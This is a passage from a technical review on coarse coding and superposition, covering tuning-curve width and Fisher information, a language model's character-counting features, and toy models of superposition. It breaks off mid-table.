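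A more tolerant rule solves this problem but reduces capacity. If a triple counts as present when 75 per cent of its units are active, the memory can hold only about 20 random triples before the strongest absent one typically reaches the same level. At that load a false reading is about as likely as not, so the capacity at P = 0.01 must be lower. DCPS stayed far below all of these limits. In its longest reported run, which had more than 1,000 rule firings without an error, its working memory held two triples at a time.

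## Wide or narrow tuning: later tests in brains and trained networks

The accuracy law of 1986, A ∝ N·rᵈ⁻¹, applies to units that are either on or off and never make mistakes. A neuron, by contrast, typically fires most when a stimulus is at the centre of its receptive field and less towards the edge, and the number of impulses varies each time the same stimulus appears. Its tuning curve plots its average response against the position of the stimulus. For such neurons, whether wide tuning curves still improve accuracy depends mainly on the number of dimensions.

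The usual tool for such questions is Fisher information, which limits how precisely a value can be estimated from noisy responses. If the Fisher information is J, no unbiased estimate can have a standard error smaller than 1/√J. If the units respond independently with Poisson noise (variance equal to the mean), each unit adds to J the squared slope of its tuning curve, divided by its average response. A small change in the stimulus alters a unit's response most where the curve is steep, and a unit adds nothing at the peak of its curve, where it fires most but the slope is zero.

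### What noise does to the accuracy law

Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, worked out how Fisher information changes when all the tuning curves in a population become wider or narrower together. They found

J ∝ N·rᵈ⁻².

(The original notation is σ for r and D for d.) Wider tuning curves therefore give less information about a one-dimensional stimulus, the same amount about a two-dimensional one, and more about a stimulus with three or more dimensions. The rule holds for any shape of curve and any probability distribution of impulses, and with some correlated noise between neurons.

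For bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves and Poisson noise, the full formula is short. If r is the standard deviation of the curve, the space has sides of length 1, and a unit fires m impulses on average when the stimulus is at its centre, then

J = N·m·(2π)^(d/2)·rᵈ⁻².

In both laws, the number of units that respond to a stimulus is proportional to rᵈ. Under the 1986 law, a moving dot travels a distance proportional to r to cross a zone, so each of these units changes state at a rate proportional to 1/r, and the product is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹. With noisy, graded units, the slope of each unit's tuning curve is also proportional to 1/r, but Fisher information depends on the square of the slope, so the product is proportional to rᵈ⁻².

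Accuracy, meaning the number of positions a network can reliably distinguish, is proportional to √J rather than to the Fisher information J itself, so the two laws differ by more than one power of r. The table shows the effect of doubling every field's width.

| Dimensions (d) | Accuracy, sharp noiseless fields | Fisher information, noisy bell-shaped curves | Positions distinguished, noisy curves |
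|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1.41 |
| 6 | × 32 | × 16 | × 4 |

Noise alone doesn't account for the lower exponent. Suppose Hinton's on-off units keep their sharp edges but each is in the wrong state one time in ten. If two positions differ in five units, a majority vote over those five picks the wrong position less than 1 per cent of the time. The dot therefore has to cross about five boundaries instead of one before the units reliably show that it has moved. This divides the accuracy by about five, whatever the radius, and leaves the exponent at d − 1.

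The exponent falls because widening a bell-shaped curve also makes its sides shallower. Suppose the response drops from high to low over a strip of width b at the edge of each field. Only units whose edge strip contains the stimulus are informative. Their number is proportional to N·rᵈ⁻¹·b, and each adds an amount proportional to 1/b² to J, so J is proportional to N·rᵈ⁻¹/b. If b stays fixed while the fields grow, J is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹. If b grows in proportion to r, as it does when the whole curve stretches, J is proportional to rᵈ⁻². Hinton and colleagues assumed perfectly sharp edges, whereas Zhang and Sejnowski assumed stretched curves, which are closer to what neuroscientists usually record.

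Fields can also have different widths in different dimensions. According to *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, the best way to represent one feature accurately is to tune narrowly to it and broadly to everything else. In the Gaussian formula, the information about the first dimension is proportional to r₂·r₃·…·r_d / r₁. The d − 1 widths in the numerator account for the exponent in the 1986 law, and dividing by r₁ lowers that exponent by one when all the widths are equal. A code cannot do this for every dimension at once. If units for the position and orientation of a line become half as wide in position and twice as wide in orientation, the smallest possible error in position halves and the error in orientation doubles.

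### How narrow is too narrow

A group of units can give a smooth reading only if their tuning curves overlap somewhat, and very narrow curves leave gaps. The rule for one dimension therefore shouldn't be taken literally, since it implies that curves should be as narrow as possible.

Baldi and Heiligenberg (1988), in *How sensory maps could enhance resolution*, analysed a model that Heiligenberg had proposed the year before, in which a row of sensors responds to progressively higher values of a stimulus. All the sensors excite a single further neuron, each with a strength proportional to its place in the row (Zhang and Miller, *A Model for Resolution Enhancement (Hyperacuity) in Sensory Representation*). Baldi and Heiligenberg found that as the tuning curves widen, this neuron's response rapidly becomes almost linear in the value of the stimulus. For Gaussian curves, a direct calculation gives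 a ripple of about 1.4 per cent in the middle of a long row when the standard deviation is half the spacing between sensors, and less than one part in ten million when it equals the spacing. In one dimension, then, overlap provides nearly all its benefit once the curves are about as wide as their spacing.

Their result concerns average responses without noise. Snippe and Koenderink, who cite Hinton's 1981 paper, calculated in *Discrimination thresholds for channel-coded systems* (1992) how well an ideal observer could distinguish stimuli using noisy receptors with smooth, overlapping tuning curves. They found that hyperacuity, the ability to judge positions more finely than the spacing of the receptors, is a natural property of such systems. The central claim of the 1986 chapter, that imprecise units can give a precise reading, therefore still holds when there is noise, even where the advice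 to make the fields as wide as possible does not.

Narrow curves can do harm that does not show up in Fisher information. Suppose that the earlier network of 1,000 units on a square has Gaussian curves, and that each unit fires one impulse on average when the dot is at its centre. Fisher information then gives a smallest standard error of about 0.013 for any width. With r = 0.05, the dot triggers about 16 impulses in the whole network. With r = 0.01, it triggers only 0.6 on average, and more than half the time no unit fires at all, which leaves the network with no information about where the dot is. Wide and narrow curves therefore perform equally well in two dimensions only if the units have time to fire enough impulses.

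*Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations* (2012) also reports that Fisher information is a good guide for populations of around 100 neurons but can mislead for fewer than about 50. *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints* (2019) describes the same problem when a network has only a short time to respond.

### Energy, boundaries and shared noise

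The same 2019 paper minimizes the actual decoding error while limiting the firing rate of each neuron and of the whole population. Without the population limit, the problem has no finite best width. The Gaussian formula suggests why. The stimulus triggers N·m·(2π)^(d/2)·rᵈ impulses in total, and J equals this number divided by r². Each impulse from a wide field is less informative, so wide fields do better in three or more dimensions only because they produce so many more impulses. If the energy available fixes the total number of impulses, narrower fields are better in any number of dimensions, until the units reach their maximum firing rates or too few of them respond.

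A limited range of stimuli has a similar effect. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, extended Zhang and Sejnowski's analysis to finite spaces. They found that narrow tuning is better in one and two dimensions, and that there is a best width in three or more. Widening the curves always brings in more units in an infinite space, but in a finite space there are eventually no more units to bring in. For a stimulus at the centre of a cube filled evenly with Gaussian units, the formula gives the most information when the standard deviation is about a fifth of the cube's side. The size of the space, which Hinton and colleagues thought unimportant in practice, can therefore matter when only one stimulus is present.

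The most general objection concerns noise that several neurons share. In *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, Pouget and colleagues (1999) attributed the common belief that sharpening tuning curves improves a code, up to a point, to faulty analysis or wrong assumptions about noise. They concluded that nobody can say in general whether narrow or wide curves are better without knowing how the noise in different neurons is related.

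For example, suppose small eye movements shift the image of the dot by about 0.02. All 1,000 units then respond to the shifted position, and no choice of width can bring the error below 0.02. Ten times as many units would reduce the total error only from about 0.024 to 0.020. Shared noise also arises when a network sharpens its own tuning curves, for example through lateral inhibition. The sharpened layer cannot carry more information about the stimulus than the layer that feeds it, although a calculation that assumed independent noise would show a gain in one dimension. Zhang and Sejnowski's rule is best read as describing what happens when tuning width changes but the noise does not.

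### More than one stimulus

All these results concern a single stimulus, so they leave out crowding. In *Optimal information encoding for multiple, simultaneously presented stimuli*, Pieczkowski, York and colleagues (2012) described the single-stimulus case as relatively well understood.

Tuning width matters even on a plane when there are two dots. Suppose that two equally strong dots are presented to the network of 1,000 Gaussian units, and that each unit's average response is the sum of its responses to the two. When the dots are close together, the combined activity is almost the same as it would be for two dots at their midpoint, and the network can measure their separation only from a slight broadening of the active region. The error in the measured separation is about as large as the separation itself when the dots are 0.036 apart for r = 0.05, and 0.050 apart for r = 0.1. Doubling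 the width therefore worsens resolution by about 40 per cent, although it does not affect how precisely the network can locate a single dot.

In general, this smallest separation is proportional to r^(1 − d/4). By this measure, wide fields harm resolution in fewer than four dimensions and help in more than four, where the extra units outweigh the extra blur. The calculation also gives some support to Hinton's 1981 remark that overlap need not be fatal if units give graded responses, since the dots can be closer together than the width of a field. But it assumes that the number of dots is known, the dots are equally strong, and responses add up.

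Responses in the cortex often combine in other ways. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015) analyses several rules that fit recordings from cortical neurons, and finds that some of them make it much harder to decode the individual objects. These rules usually impair decoding more than even a large reduction in the strength of the neurons' responses. Keemink and van Rossum (2017) found that a uniform population with broad tuning can represent a single stimulus without bias, but when it represents several at once, the estimates can be biased and strongly correlated with each other. The bias disappears if there is no noise, but it shrinks only slowly as the noise falls. Competition between the stimuli can reduce the bias, much as DCPS used competition to pick one triple out of several.

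### Width and the speed of learning

Coarse coding also has a long history in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards which actions to take. A standard textbook demonstration shows how field width affects what a network learns from examples, separating the effects early in learning from those at the end.

A simple learner is trained on a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between two levels. Each unit is on when the input falls within its field, which is an interval, and off otherwise. The output is the sum of the weights of the active units. Three versions of the learner each have about 50 units, with narrow, medium or broad fields. After each example, the learner adjusts the weights of the active units, so broad fields spread the correction over a wide range of inputs and narrow fields confine it to close neighbours. After 10 or 40 examples, the three learned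 functions look very different, and the one from narrow fields is bumpy. After 10,240 examples, they are almost the same. The width of the fields controls how the network generalizes at first, but the finest detail it can learn depends mainly on the number of units.

This agrees with the noiseless law for one dimension, in which width does not affect accuracy. The demonstration cannot show the advantage of wide fields in higher dimensions. It also does not test Zhang and Sejnowski's rule, because the examples contained no noise.

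In a second demonstration, the learner estimates the value of each of 1,000 positions along a line, using either one row of intervals, each 200 positions long, or 50 such rows, each shifted four positions from the one before. The 50 rows give a much smaller error, but they need roughly 300 units, while one row needs only five. The comparison shows that overlap makes coarse units precise, as in Albus's controller, but not that it saves units.

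### A language model that counts characters

In these examples a designer chose the fields. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found broad, overlapping fields that had developed through training in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model receives text as tokens, chunks averaging about four characters, with no indication of their length. It can still continue text whose lines all break at a fixed width, so it must keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

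To find out how the model represents the count, they used a method that breaks a network's activity down into a large "dictionary" of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 10 million directions in their dictionary, ten responded smoothly to the number of characters since the last break. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions features. In the terms used here, they act as units with receptive fields, and the features are the counts from 1 to 150. (They will be called detectors below.)

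Two or three detectors are active at most counts. The network's average activity for the 150 counts traces a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variation. The ten detectors reproduce this curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model uses the curve by taking a line of 42 characters and replacing the activity in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the curve's main dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

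These numbers support the claim about coarse coding's precision more strongly than the claim that it saves units. Classifiers trained to read the count from an early layer had a typical error of 5 characters, about a quarter of the width of a 20-character field. But that error is too large for the network to tell all 150 counts apart at that layer. Ten noiseless on-off units with evenly spaced edges would divide the range into about 20 steps, with a typical error of about 2 characters. For a one-dimensional quantity, the model's code at this layer is therefore no finer than Hinton's boundary count would allow.

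Gurnee and colleagues attribute the broad fields to the model's limited number of spare dimensions, although noise favours narrow fields when the encoded variable is one-dimensional. A separate perpendicular direction for each count would take 150 dimensions, while a single direction would crowd neighbouring counts together. As a simplified case, they took 150 points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and projected them into five dimensions. If N dimensions contribute equally in such a circle, the similarity between two counts first falls to zero when they are 150/N apart, which is 30 counts in five dimensions and 10 in fifteen. In this case N determines the width of the fields, whereas in the 1986 law r and N are chosen independently.

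The compression also makes distant counts interfere slightly with each other, because the similarity becomes negative beyond that first zero and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in both the model and the circle.

The fields become wider at higher counts, as they do in animals' perception of number, but narrower from one layer to the next. Hinton and colleagues had expected representations to become coarser as they interact. Later components in the language model sharpen the first estimate of the count by combining it with more information about token lengths.

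Something like coarse coding appears again when the model computes how much room is left on the line. Its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines. One head has about the same output whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The outputs of two others vary most over different ranges, and the sum of all three outputs distinguishes all the values.

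The last step, deciding whether to break the line, is closer to the separate X and Y groups of 1986. The decision depends on the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, which the model represents in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions. A weighted sum is enough to determine which of two lengths is greater, although it cannot pick out arbitrary pairs of coordinates. There is also no binding problem, because there is only one line and one next word. A dividing plane based on these dimensions separated breaks from non-breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

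The count is relevant at almost every token, so its six dimensions are almost always in use. Gurnee and colleagues note that this makes the dimensions less likely to share space with other information. The study is therefore weak evidence about the superposition of unrelated features, which depends on those features rarely occurring together.

They also produced a counterpart to the visual illusions that Hinton and colleagues took as a sign of coarse coding. Inserting the characters @@ into a line disrupted the model's prediction of the line break, while most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect. In records of changes to computer code, @@ marks a place where counting might sensibly restart, and some attention heads responded to it as if it were a line break. The illusion comes from this misapplied cue and is unrelated to the width of the fields.

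Follow-up work on open models has so far given mixed results. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used the same line-breaking task and found dictionary directions with hill-shaped tuning curves for position in the line, so such fields are not unique to Claude. It also found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which repeated part of the study on models including Llama 3.1 8B, reports a disagreement with Anthropic's account. The broad, overlapping fields seem more likely to recur in other models than the exact numbers of detectors and dimensions found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

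## Toy models of superposition and the effect of sparsity

Language models can use a character count at almost every token, but most features, such as a reference to a particular person or a clause about music, are rarely relevant. There are many more of these rare features than a model has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when a network stores rare features in shared dimensions. Several other researchers soon replicated the main results, and most later work on the capacity of superposition builds on them.

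The activity of N units is a point in a space of N dimensions. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that a feature that is present moves the point along its direction by an amount equal to the feature's value. At most N directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than N features must let some directions overlap. This is called superposition. Each feature that is present then changes the values read for the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

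### The network and its data

The input x is a list of F numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 − S. (The paper writes n for F and m for N.) The network compresses the list to N numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far the activity points along each direction. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each reading, and the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

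L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear network, which is the same except that it has no ReLU. Its loss is proportional to

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap.

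Two equally important features on one dimension show why the linear network gains nothing from overlap. Each direction is then a single number, w₁ or w₂, and the formula simplifies to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)². This can't fall below 1, which is the loss from storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. If one feature is more important, dropping the less important one is strictly best. In general, the linear network keeps the N most important features. Sparsity doesn't change this, because it multiplies the whole loss by the same factor.

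### What the ReLU and the bias do

Suppose that only feature i is present, with a value of 1, and that all directions have length 1. The reading for any other feature j should be zero, but it is Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ before the ReLU. If the two directions point away from each other, the product is negative and the ReLU removes it. This negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

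Directions less than 90 degrees apart produce positive interference, which the ReLU doesn't remove. At 72 degrees, the false reading is about 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would cancel it but would also reduce the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks had slightly negative biases that cancelled only part of the interference, and slightly longer directions that made up for the lost signal.

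The ReLU filters out interference less well when several features are present, because their interference adds up and also distorts readings that should be positive. Low density helps by making such inputs rare. With five features, two or more are present in 81 per cent of inputs at a density of 0.5, but in only 8 per cent at a density of 0.1.

### What the networks stored as density fell

In their smallest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network behaved like a linear one, storing the two most important features at right angles and dropping the other three. When each feature was present with probability 0.2, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At a probability of 0.1, it stored all five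 as a pentagon.

"Toy Models of Superposition" then used 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. At full density, the network again kept only the five most important features. As density fell, it first put less important features into antipodal pairs and gave the most important ones their own dimensions. At low density, all the features it stored shared dimensions, and the biases became negative. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions, each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before, gave almost the same results.

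### Two features on one dimension

The smallest case, in which two equally important features have to share one dimension, shows where the change comes from. Let p = 1 − S be the density.

Without sharing, the network stores the first feature exactly and sets the reading for the second to its average value, p/2. The loss is the variance of the second feature:

L (one dropped) = p/3 − p²/4.

With sharing, the weights are 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both readings are correct. If both are present, with values of 0.8 and 0.3, the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so

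L (antipodal pair) = 2 · p² · 1/6 = p²/3.

| Density | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with an antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The pair has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Adjusting its bias as well raises this threshold to roughly 0.6. At low density, the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to how often it occurs, while the loss from sharing is proportional to how often the two features occur together. Making the features ten times rarer reduces the first loss about tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

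When the two features are equally strong, they cancel out and the network's output shows both as absent. Ghosts in a symbol memory are the opposite error, in which a symbol that was never stored appears to be present.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one dimension, varying the density from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They plotted whether each network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored both as an antipodal pair. The boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp. Comparing the calculated losses of the three solutions gave a similar diagram, in which the best weights jump from one solution to another where their losses cross.

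The calculation above extends to unequal features. If the less important one has I times the importance of the other, the pair has a lower loss than dropping it when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The density at which superposition begins depends on the features' relative importance. The threshold is 0.57 for two equally important features, 0.44 when one is half as important as the other, and 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. In the run with 20 features, the formula suggests that the fifth and sixth features would start to share a dimension at a density of about 0.5, but the first and sixth only below about 0.24. This fits the order in which features lost their dedicated dimensions in the trained networks.

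The diagram also depends on details of the model. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found an additional solution at high density, in which both weights are about 0.71 and have the same sign. The network then estimates each feature as the average of the two. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and using a bias to fill in its average, so averaging is a good substitute when there is no bias. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams and found that they looked quite different when other functions replaced the ReLU.

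The distribution of feature values also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), analyzes the same pair with features that are either 0 or 1. If the network outputs zero for the dropped feature, the pair has the lower loss below a density of one half. If the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead, the threshold falls to one third. The survey also describes a model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which sharing can be optimal only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when the density p is below 0.6.

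### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The squared length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths gives the approximate number of stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. As density fell, this number stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of densities instead of declining smoothly, because the networks stored most features as antipodal pairs.

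They also defined a measure for individual features:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ has the same direction as Wᵢ but length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In an antipodal pair, the sum is 1 + 1, so each feature has half a dimension. In a pentagon, each direction overlaps two others by 0.31 and two by −0.81. The sum of the squares is 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. The trained features clustered at the values for a few regular shapes.

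| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Features that fit in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 |

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the fractions added up to N when the features were efficiently packed. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed N, so once it reaches N, one feature's fraction can grow only if another's shrinks. The shapes may not occur in other networks. Elhage and colleagues thought they seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly specific to the toy model.

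The shapes distort when features differ in density or occur together. In a pentagon of features with a density of 0.05, the others moved towards a feature as it was made rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two pairs. Networks tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions and features that always occurred together at right angles. If there was no room for right angles, they put the features that always occurred together side by side or merged them. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the two features in every pair merged at densities of about 0.25 to 0.5, and none merged below 0.05. The number of features that fit therefore depends on both how rare they are and which ones occur together.

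### What compressed sensing implies

Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Finding F unknown numbers normally takes F equations, but far fewer can be enough if nearly all the numbers are zero.

Suppose only one number in a list of a million is nonzero. The sum of the list equals that number. Multiplying each number by its position in the list before summing gives the nonzero number times its position. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the position, so two sums are enough to recover the whole list.

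This trick is fragile, since an error of a few parts in a million can give the wrong position. A more robust method uses random weights and needs on the order of K · log(F/K) sums, where K is the maximum number of nonzero entries. A computer then finds the list that matches the observed sums and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This provably recovers the right list if the weights nearly preserve the length of every sparse list, a condition called the restricted isometry property.

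The compressed activity h = Wx is also a set of N weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues argue that if a toy network recovered every list with up to K features present, and its weights had the restricted isometry property, its output could serve as the first step of a compressed-sensing method. A known lower limit for such methods would then apply to the network, so N would have to be at least of the order of K · log(F/K). Replacing K with the average number of features present, F(1 − S), gives

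N ≳ −F(1 − S) · log(1 − S).

The substitution is correct because F/K is 1/(1 − S). In the result, −log(1 − S) is the information gained from learning that a particular feature is present, and F(1 − S) is the average number of features present. But the formula is useful only at low density. At a density of 1 it gives zero, although a network needs F dimensions to recover F independent features that are always present.

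Ignoring the unknown constant, the formula allows about 4 features per dimension at a density of 0.1, 22 at 0.01 and 145 at 0.001. At a fixed density, the number of features is proportional to N. The common statement that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions applies when K is fixed instead, so that density falls as F grows. The formula for symbol memories also gives exponential growth when K is fixed.

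The bound is best read as a guide to how the required number of dimensions grows, not as a strict limit on what the trained networks could do. The argument requires accurate recovery of every sparse list, whereas training minimizes the average error and so allows occasional large errors. An antipodal pair maps the list (1, 1) to zero, so it violates the restricted isometry property for any K of 2 or more, yet the networks used such pairs over a wide range of densities. The average number of features present is also lower than the maximum. With 400 features and a density of 0.01, the average is four, but about 5 per cent of inputs have eight or more.

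### How the reading method affects capacity

The toy network reads its features with a single matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is far less powerful than a search over possible lists. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different methods need. With suitable weights, a search needs on the order of K · log(F/K) dimensions. For one fixed linear map to read every combination of K features within a set error, on the order of K² · log F dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that such a map needs at least about (K²/log K) · log(F/K) dimensions, provided K grows no faster than log F.

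Doubling the number of features present therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for a search, but nearly quadruples the number needed for a linear reading. The number needed to guarantee a symbol memory's capacity grows in much the same quadratic way, for a similar reason.

There is no general formula of this kind for the ReLU, because its performance depends on the values the features take. For Shi and colleagues' pair of 0-or-1 features, the ReLU recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature at a density of 0.01, while the best linear reading recovers only half at any density. A researcher who tests a network with a linear method could therefore underestimate how well the network has stored a feature.

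### Computing with features in superposition

A network has to store features and also compute new ones from them. Elhage and colleagues trained a second kind of toy network to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 units. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two units if units aren't shared, so 40 units are enough for only 20 features. Each unit served a single feature when the features were dense, but the network handled more features than it had units when they were sparse enough.

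Some of the trained units gave unequal weights to the features they represented. For example, a unit might receive one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −1/2, and send its activity to the corresponding outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the unit's activity is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the first output but also an incorrect 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activity is 1/2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the second output and only 1/4 to the first. Another unit suppresses the second output when the first feature would cause the large error, and the ReLU at the output sets the resulting negative value to zero.

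In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many units a network needs to detect every pair of features that occur together. Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most K are present at once. The obvious design uses a separate unit for each pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 1,000 features require 499,500 units.

In their design, each unit instead receives a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are present. To compute whether features a and b occur together, the network averages the activity of all the units that receive both. If a is present with some other feature c but without b, the units that receive all three still respond, but they are a small minority of those that receive a and b, so the average stays close to zero. Each unit thus has a broad receptive field that covers many pairs.

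If each input feature has its own dimension, the number of units needed for a fixed K grows only as a power of the logarithm of F. If the input is itself in superposition, the number grows faster. For that case, the paper's summary gives a number on the order of F^(2/3) and one of its theorems gives √F, both leaving out logarithmic factors. These factors can be very large. The proof for separate inputs uses (log F)⁸/ε² units for an error of ε, which, taken literally, is about 130 billion units for a million features and an error of 0.1, compared with 500 billion for the obvious design. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide network with random weights makes all the pairs readable before any training, but they did not test whether trained networks use this method.

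Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on how many new features a network can compute. They derived it from the amount of information the network's weights must hold. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange a million features into any order, depending on its weights. Specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix of 8-bit weights needs at least about 1,500 units on each side, however the units are used.

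In general, they showed that computing F new features takes at least on the order of √(F · log F) units, so N units can compute at most about N²/log N features. They also described a network that comes close to this minimum, detecting any chosen set of pairs with about √F · log F units, provided only a few features are present at once. Under the same condition, a layer can store F features in as few as log F dimensions, so it can store exponentially more features than it can compute.

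Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any selection of new features and pass them on in superposition. It does not apply to Hänni and colleagues' design, which detects about F²/2 pairs with far fewer than F units. That design always performs the same task, so its weights do not have to specify which pairs to detect.

Both papers prove what weights could achieve, so they do not show what networks learn. *Compressed Computation (2025)* studied a toy model of detecting all pairs, and the model did not come close to Adler and Shavit's limits. It had a restricted number of units but plenty of weights.

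### Evidence from trained networks

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, searched small networks trained on logical formulas for the kind of code that Adler and Shavit had proposed. Suppose a network must detect when features 3 and 6 are both present. In the proposed code, both features have positive weights to the same few units, such as units 4 and 10, and each of these units computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Other pairs have their own sets of units, and the sets can overlap slightly. Each set is a pattern in the sense used for symbol memories, except that its units perform a computation as well as register a symbol.

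Adler and colleagues found these patterns by examining only the signs of the trained weights. The patterns appeared much more often than expected by chance and emerged gradually during training. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer, which Adler and colleagues attributed to a lack of room for more patterns with little overlap. The networks did not seem to switch to another method as accuracy fell. This is good evidence that training can produce such codes, but most of the networks had only one hidden layer, and all the tasks were artificial.

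Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to try to explain why the loss of large language models falls as a power of their size. They trained toy networks with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at each step. In their version, negative weight decay instead pushed the length of every direction towards 1.

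With positive weight decay, the networks stored few features beyond the N most common ones. The loss came mainly from the features they left out, so how fast it fell with N depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, the theory predicts that the loss falls only as 1/√N. With negative weight decay, the networks stored nearly all the features, and the loss fell approximately as 1/N for many frequency distributions.

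Geometry explains the second result. When F directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible in N dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is

(F − N)/(N(F − 1)),

which is close to 1/N when F is much larger than N. With 1,000 features, it is 0.019 in 50 dimensions and 0.009 in 100. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore roughly halves the interference, and the loss falls with it.

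Even when an input in these experiments contained only one feature on average, which was the default, the networks could end up with almost no superposition or a great deal of it, depending on the weight decay. Sparsity makes superposition worthwhile, but the training method also affects whether a network develops it. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss.

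Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, which represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The token directions overlapped as strong superposition predicts, and the loss fell approximately as 1/N. This evidence is indirect, since other effects of greater size could also reduce the loss at this rate. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider its mechanism unproven.

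## How much of the modern tradeoff the earlier work contained

Hinton and colleagues' coarse code, Rosenfeld and Touretzky's symbol memory, and Elhage and colleagues' toy network can all represent more features than they have units or dimensions, but only if the features are sparse. They are otherwise quite different.

| | Coarse code (1986) | Symbol memory (1988) | Toy model (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
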